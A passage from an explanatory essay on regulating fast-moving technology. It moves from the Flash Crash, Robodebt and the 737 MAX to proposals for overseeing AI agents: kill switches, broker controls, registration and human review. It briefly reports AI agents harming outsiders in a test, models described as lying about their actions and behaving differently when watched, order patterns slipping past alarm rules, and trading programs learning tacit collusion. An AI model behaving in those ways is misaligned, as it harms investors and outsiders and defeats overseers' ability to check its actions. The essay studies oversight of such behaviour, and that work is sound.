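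Hindsight is the more serious difficulty for the Flash Crash. University of Delaware Library's *Flash Crash*, a page from an exhibition on Kaufman's career, calls his warnings "vindicated". But the letter to Schapiro that starts the 293-day count, catalogued by the same library as Kaufman (2009), was mainly about rules that favoured sophisticated investors over everyone else, according to International Business Times' *U.S. senator wants broad SEC market review*. It did not predict a crash of this kind. The SEC Historical Society recalls that nobody was sure at the time whether the changes in the market were a problem. In a January 2010 statement published by the SEC, one commissioner said the agency needed to understand the market better before adopting final rule changes. That was a reasonable view, and 35 days is a fairer measure than 293 of how fast the SEC responded.

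The same excuse does not work for Robodebt or the 737 MAX, because in both cases a warning named the thing that later failed. The Australian lawyers questioned income averaging itself, and a Boeing representative asked in 2015 about the failure of a single sensor. Robodebt officials also hid the problem, which suggests they did not think the warning was meaningless. In the preface reprinted by Tasmanian Times, Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of legal basis from coming out.

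Even a precise warning can be wrong. The hydrogen theory of boiler explosions was detailed too, but a law based on it would have regulated the wrong thing.

### The case for writing fewer rules

Dickinson argues against faster lawmaking, the usual answer to the pacing problem, without assuming that regulators are lazy or corrupt. Fraud, negligence and contract law already apply to new technology. A legislature that adds a special law must guess how the technology will develop, and much of what it needs to know is scattered among engineers and users who could not write it down if asked. It therefore turns to large companies, which recommend rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. If the legislature guesses wrong, the law is hard to repeal because firms have by then built their businesses around it.

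A regulator that approves a dangerous drug gets the blame, but nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for an effective one. Regulators therefore have reason to be too cautious, and the public cannot easily tell when they are.

Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress wrote it to catch people who broke into government and financial computers, then in 1996 extended it to practically any machine on the internet. Its ban on exceeding "authorized access" could then cover an employee who checked personal email at work. The Supreme Court did not narrow the ban until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for private reasons.

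Several of the cases support him. The first steamboat law's safety-valve rule may have caused explosions, and Congress failed to update the law that followed. Device law encouraged manufacturers to leave known weaknesses in their models. FOSTA led Craigslist to close lawful personal ads. Boeing's influence over its own certification is a fair example of capture. Section 230 is a special law for one technology, and Congress has hardly changed it in 30 years.

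The share-price rules are the best evidence on the other side. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Stock Circuit Breaker Rules after May 6 Market Collapse* (2010) reports that the first pauses were due to expire on 10 December 2010, six months after they began. The SEC extended them that September to shares in the Russell 1000 index, and within two years of the first pauses it had approved the price bands that replaced them. Regulators have to revisit a rule that has an expiry date, and the SEC could change this one without waiting for Congress.

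Researchers have also tested whether American rulemaking has become as slow as its critics say. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) uses rules that the Interior Department proposed and issued between 1950 and 1990 to compare the years up to 1975 with the later period, when courts, Congress and the White House had supposedly made rulemaking too cumbersome. In the later period, the department still issued many rules relatively quickly. The Regulatory Review cites an older study of 150 environmental rules that found almost no link between White House review and delay.

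Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets them, and that people who know particular agencies well describe serious delays. Pierce has a point, because matching the speed of 1960 is not enough if agencies now need to make rules faster. The Interior Department mostly manages land and wildlife, which change more slowly than software. A count of rules also omits those an agency never attempted.

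Dickinson's alternative also has a mixed record. He wants courts to adapt general law case by case, but the court in the Prodigy case did that, and its ruling punished services for removing abuse. Congress fixed that problem in under nine months, whereas Grant Bauserman's lawsuit over Michigan's fraud findings took more than eight years. Even the computer fraud law, which Dickinson blames on Congress, stayed too broad for decades partly because lower courts disagreed about its meaning.

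The objection is strongest against a statute that fixes a number or a category and gives nobody the power to revise it. It is much weaker against a temporary rule that a regulator can change, although someone still has to collect the evidence for changing it.

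## What the cases imply for overseeing AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. For example, an agent could compare fares, book a flight and pay for it, whereas a chatbot might just suggest one.

Financial firms are still cautious about letting agents act alone. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed British firms in 2026. Of those that completed the survey, 80% used agents to support human decisions, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports that about 100 firms completed it and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. Some brokers' customers have moved faster. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena,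 2026) notes that the American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September.

Regulators are considering overseeing AI agents with many of the instruments they used on earlier automated systems, but those instruments depended on conditions that may not hold for agents.

### Stopping agents automatically

After the Flash Crash, American regulators relied heavily on circuit breakers. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea of something similar for AI in her speech *Agents of change* (30 June 2026). She worried that agents might respond in the same way to the same trigger and make a stressed market more volatile. She suggested that researchers could explore limits or kill switches that would slow or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose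 a rule.

In April, Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). One of the Bank's projects is a joint simulation with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's central bank, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). Large language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and researchers compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. The project is still under way.

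Wang and Saxena ran a simulation in which they first gave three language models some shares and some news. All three sold everything after reading a fake headline. The models did the same after reading a fake press release that in 2000 had wiped $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, an American technology company, in 16 minutes.

The researchers then put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions into an artificial market. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole holding in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. In a separate test without fake news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a 9.2% crash, about the size of the 2010 crash, to 17.3%.

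The pause that American exchanges apply to large companies' shares did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. The real rule waits 15 seconds, so it is better suited to sustained selling than to a single burst. Automatic halts and strict loss limits prevented both kinds of damage in the simulation, provided they worked outside the language model and did not have to wait for its answer. None of the 15 academic trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed described such a halt.

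The simulation probably overstates the danger, because real agents would differ more than the simulated ones did. In some laboratory experiments, language models have followed the crowd less than people do, although researchers could make them herd by telling them to maximise profit. But a market copes with foolish traders partly because their mistakes cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of the research, notes that agents running the same model may make the same mistakes.

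Exchanges can use circuit breakers because they can see every trade, measure a fall in price and refuse further orders. An agent that sends emails or writes software does not act through a single venue, and there is no price that would trigger a halt. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had taken harmful actions against outsiders during a test, but said no damage resulted. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, alone or in groups.

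Even in finance, some of the dangers lie outside exchanges. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents could speed up movements of deposits, even if each agent worked as intended. Suppose a million customers have agents that move their savings to whichever bank looks safest, and all the agents read the same rumour about one bank. If each agent moves £5,000 out, that bank loses £5 billion, perhaps within minutes. A regulator could limit withdrawals, but customers need their money for rent and food, and any agent that predicted a limit would have a reason to withdraw sooner.

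A trading halt leaves everyone holding what they held a moment earlier, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. A kill switch for agents may therefore need a safe way to finish or undo the work.

### Making the gatekeeper responsible

The Market Access Rule makes brokers responsible for their customers' orders. Brokers can run the same checks on orders from AI agents, but these checks have costs and gaps. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured both in a simulated market.

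The researchers gave two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, legitimate trading jobs. In one job, the model had to buy 40 lots (standard trading quantities) cheaply. In the other, it was a market maker. Once a minute for 12 minutes, the model received the order book and a record of its own trades, and replied with new orders. The researchers replayed the same market conditions with and without pre-trade controls, and with and without a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

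Neither model set off an alarm in the buying job. As market makers, both sometimes traded with themselves when a new order matched one of their own older ones, Sonnet much more often than Haiku. Such trades can mislead others about how much demand there is.

| Sonnet as market maker | Sessions with a self-trade | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|
| No controls or reminder | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
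| Reminder only | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Pre-trade controls only | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Both | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The controls rejected any order that would have caused a self-trade, so a score of zero was guaranteed and does not show that the agent had become more careful. They also cut Sonnet's completed trading by about 15%. Most of that reduction was unrelated to self-trades, since 63 of the 89 rejected orders had broken a limit on how many price levels the agent could use. The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-trades but did not eliminate them, and it caused no measurable loss of trading. Haiku rarely traded with itself, and the reminder reduced its trading without any measurable benefit.

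Checking each order separately leaves another gap. A control that blocks one order for 60 lots may accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. Adding up all the agent's open orders closes this gap. The researchers' automated searches still found order patterns that the alarm rules missed. A statistical detector caught all of these patterns, but it also flagged 15% of a legitimate large market maker's sessions.

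A broker can add up six orders because all six pass through its systems. When an agent works across the internet, each gatekeeper may see only a small part of what it is doing. If the agent books refundable rooms at 40 hotels for one traveller, each hotel sees an ordinary booking. Only the company running the agent could easily count the bookings, so it makes more sense to give that company the duty to count them than to give it to the hotels. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, which at least reflects the fact that several companies may control an agent's access.

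A company can have that duty without understanding the system it runs. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of such systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

Gatekeepers can also protect themselves by shutting agents out. Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter. That may be prudent while nobody knows who will pay for an agent's mistakes. But a bank could cite safety to exclude an agent that might move its customers to a rival. Breeden warned that agentic payments could split into "walled gardens".

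### Harm without agreement or intent

Navinder Sarao's spoofing was a crime because of what he intended. Competition law similarly relies on proof that rivals agreed not to compete. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that trading programs can earn profits like a cartel's without any agreement.

The experiments build on a standard model of how informed traders behave. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $10 is really worth $13. Every 100 shares they buy between them raises the price by 10 cents, and both pay the final price.

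| What the traders do | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each buys 1,000 shares | $12.00 | $1,000 each |
| Each buys 750 shares | $11.50 | $1,125 each |
| One buys 750 and the other 1,125 | $11.88 | $844 and $1,266 |

Both traders do better if they hold back, but either can gain by cheating. If they cannot trust each other, they end up buying 1,000 shares each. A human cartel prevents this with promises and threats.

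Dou and colleagues replaced the traders with programs that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A program tries different actions, estimates the reward from each, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. These programs used only the previous round's price and value, and they could not communicate. They still learned to trade less aggressively, in one of two ways depending on the market.

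When random trading was low and prices reflected the share's true value poorly, the programs learned to punish cheating. A large enough price move led all of them to trade aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits and discouraged cheating.

In noisier markets, or markets with more accurate prices, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Aggressive trading gives more variable results. A program that tried it and was unlucky tended to abandon it, and so never collected the results that would have shown the loss was only bad luck. A program that was lucky kept trading aggressively until its luck evened out or a bad loss made it stop. Over time, all the programs settled on cautious trading and earned more than competition would have allowed.

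In both kinds of market, other investors lost money to the programs and prices became less informative. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent. Brown has a point about the word "collusion", and the researchers stress that there was no agreement, communication or intent. But the other investors lose money whether the traders agreed to collude or learned to behave as if they had, and a law against such agreements covers only the first case.

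The experiments are a proof of concept and do not show that real trading firms behave this way. All the programs used the same simple algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues doubt that a firm would break the pattern with a better algorithm, because its rivals would then improve theirs until nobody made much money. That seems too confident, since a firm might take the extra profit until its rivals caught up.

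Regulators have nevertheless raised this concern. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could behave collusively (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). More recent research, summarised in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026), suggests that AI traders could also coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices are rising.

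Since January 2026, California law AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether someone else shares the blame.

AB 316 would not make the learning traders' behaviour unlawful. It removes a defence, but a plaintiff still has to show that the defendant broke some other law. If that law forbids only agreements, the trading firms don't need the defence, because their traders made no agreement.

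Lawmakers could regulate the effect instead of the agreement. That is awkward here, because every trader is entitled to be cautious and a regulator can hardly order a fund to buy more shares. The regulator would need to find suspicious patterns across many firms. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose that regulators run their own monitoring agents on anonymised data from the whole industry. The American audit trail was slow to build, so assembling the data could take much longer than writing the software. If the monitors found a pattern that nobody had intended, changing the market's rules might be fairer than punishing the firms.

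### Approving a system that keeps changing

Boeing's early safety assessment of MCAS covered a much weaker version than the one that flew. The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent a similar gap for AI in uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits or a loan. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must assess it before putting it on the market and again after any "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

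Under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance. American law allows similar change control plans for medical devices, but the FDA has to authorise them. Under the AI Act, providers carry out most assessments for the listed high-risk uses themselves, so a provider that sets loose limits on what its system may learn might face no objection until something goes wrong.

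These duties were due to begin in August 2026. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed that year delay them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers therefore have a reason to sell early and change little afterwards, much as American device makers had a reason to leave locked models unchanged.

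An agent's behavior can also change when its provider has changed nothing. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, imagine a hedge fund whose trading system relies on another company's language model. If the supplier updates that model, the fund's trades may change even though each part of the system still seems to work. They recommend continuously comparing the system's live decisions with a baseline from its original validation, which a firm can do without seeing inside the model. Yet of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported even a formal policy for governing it.

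Some changes to an agent are easy to spot. If a company lets its customer service agent refund £500 instead of £50, or gives it access to email, the agent can do more harm even though its model hasn't changed. A plan written in advance could list the agent's tools, accounts and spending limits, and require new tests before anyone expanded them.

A plan for what other agents will do is harder to write. A shop's pricing agent might pass every test while its rivals still set prices by hand, then behave differently once those rivals use agents too. Nobody would have modified the agent, so nothing would trigger a new assessment. The AI Act also classifies systems largely by their intended use, and a general agent for shopping or booking travel is not on the high-risk list. Monitoring such agents after release therefore matters more than approving them beforehand.

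### What people can still review

Breeden said in June that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", and a rough calculation supports her. If a bank's customers have 10,000 agents that each take 20 actions a day, reviewers must check 200,000 actions daily. At 30 seconds each, that takes nearly 1,700 hours of work a day, or over 200 full-time staff. Many reviewers would soon start approving actions without looking properly, as Citigroup's trader did with the pop-up warning.

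Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it, and to decide which actions a person must approve. These would include actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting records or making certain payments. It also advises them to check that human oversight remains effective, because people who see a long series of correct actions tend to stop paying attention.

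It is sensible for reviewers to approve only an agent's big decisions, but they can then miss a small error that the agent repeats many times. If an agent overcharges 500,000 customers by £3 each, no single payment looks important, but the customers lose £1.5 million in total. Robodebt also caused harm through repetition. A reviewer would have a better chance of noticing the overcharging from daily totals and a random sample of cases than from a queue of large payments.

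Reviewers also need records that do not depend on the agent's own account. *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, says Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. She added that a human must be responsible for the models. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a payment, which customer or organisation that system represented, and what authority it had. If a customer authorised up to £500 for a flight and the agent spent £900, a bank with a record of these details could settle the dispute quickly. Without it, the customer, the airline and the company behind the agent could blame one another.

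When someone successfully contests a decision, other people affected by the same fault should get corrections too, even if they never complained. Robodebt appeals did not lead to such corrections. A law on AI agents could require any company that upholds a complaint to search its records for the same fault and repay everyone affected. This would give companies an incentive to reject the first complaint, so an outside body would need the power to order the search.

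Robodebt's victims knew which department had billed them, but someone who receives a fraudulent offer from an AI agent may not know that an agent sent it, let alone who was running it.

### Existing law or new institutions

Courts can already answer many questions about agents without a special law. A 1999 model law, adopted by almost every American state, recognises contracts made between computer programs even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Neither the model law nor the ruling required anyone to predict how language models would develop, which is a large part of Dickinson's case for relying on general law.

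Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that it will not be enough to hold an agent's user liable for what it does, because a supplier or customer may have no way to find that person. Registration solved a similar problem for companies long ago. Somebody who wants to sue a company does not have to track down its shareholders, because a public record gives the company's legal name and an address for court papers.

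Hadfield proposes that governments register agents too and link each one to a person or business accountable for it. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid. A regulator could then cancel the registration of an agent that broke the law, and banks and suppliers would have to stop doing business with it. This would give regulators a way to stop agents that no exchange can halt.

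Existing law can probably determine who should pay in many cases, but it does little to identify them, as Kenneth Zeran found with the America Online hoaxer. Identification would be useful for agents that make payments or sign contracts, even if courts never changed another rule. It would also be easier to add now than later, because AI and payment companies are still developing the protocols that agents will use.

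Registration would be much less effective against agents whose owners want to stay hidden. A bank can refuse to open an account for an unregistered agent, but a website may not be able to tell an agent from a person using a browser. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one agent. If a company runs 10,000 copies of the same program and one copy commits fraud, cancelling a registration that covers all of them could disrupt thousands of innocent customers, but cancelling only that copy's registration would achieve little if the company could immediately start another.

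Hadfield also wants developers to register their most advanced AI models with the government. They would confidentially disclose each model's size, the data they used to train it, their safety tests and what they know about its risks, but they would not have to meet any particular standard. This is a modest requirement, but a similar one might have alerted the FAA to Boeing's simulator result. The government would still need staff who could recognise a warning in the disclosures.

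Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark have made a more ambitious proposal, for "regulatory markets". Governments would set the outcomes they wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private firms to turn those outcomes into technical requirements. AI developers would choose which of these firms regulated them. The firms might update their tests much faster than a legislature could, but developers might look for lenient firms, as steamboat captains did when they chose their own inspectors. To guard against this, Hadfield would have the government oversee the private regulators and make them keep proving that their methods worked. The government would still need enough expertise to tell a good test from a weak one, which it currently lacks.

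Hadfield thinks the law may eventually have to treat some agents as legal persons, able to own property, make contracts and be sued in their own names. That would spare a supplier from tracing every deal back to a human. It could also let a company give a risky job to an agent that owned almost nothing, so that anyone the agent injured could win in court but collect very little. Many steamboat owners could not pay a judgment either. Hadfield accepts that such agents would need assets or insurance. Until an insurer can estimate the losses an agent might cause other people, it would be safer to keep a solvent person or company liable for the agent's actions.
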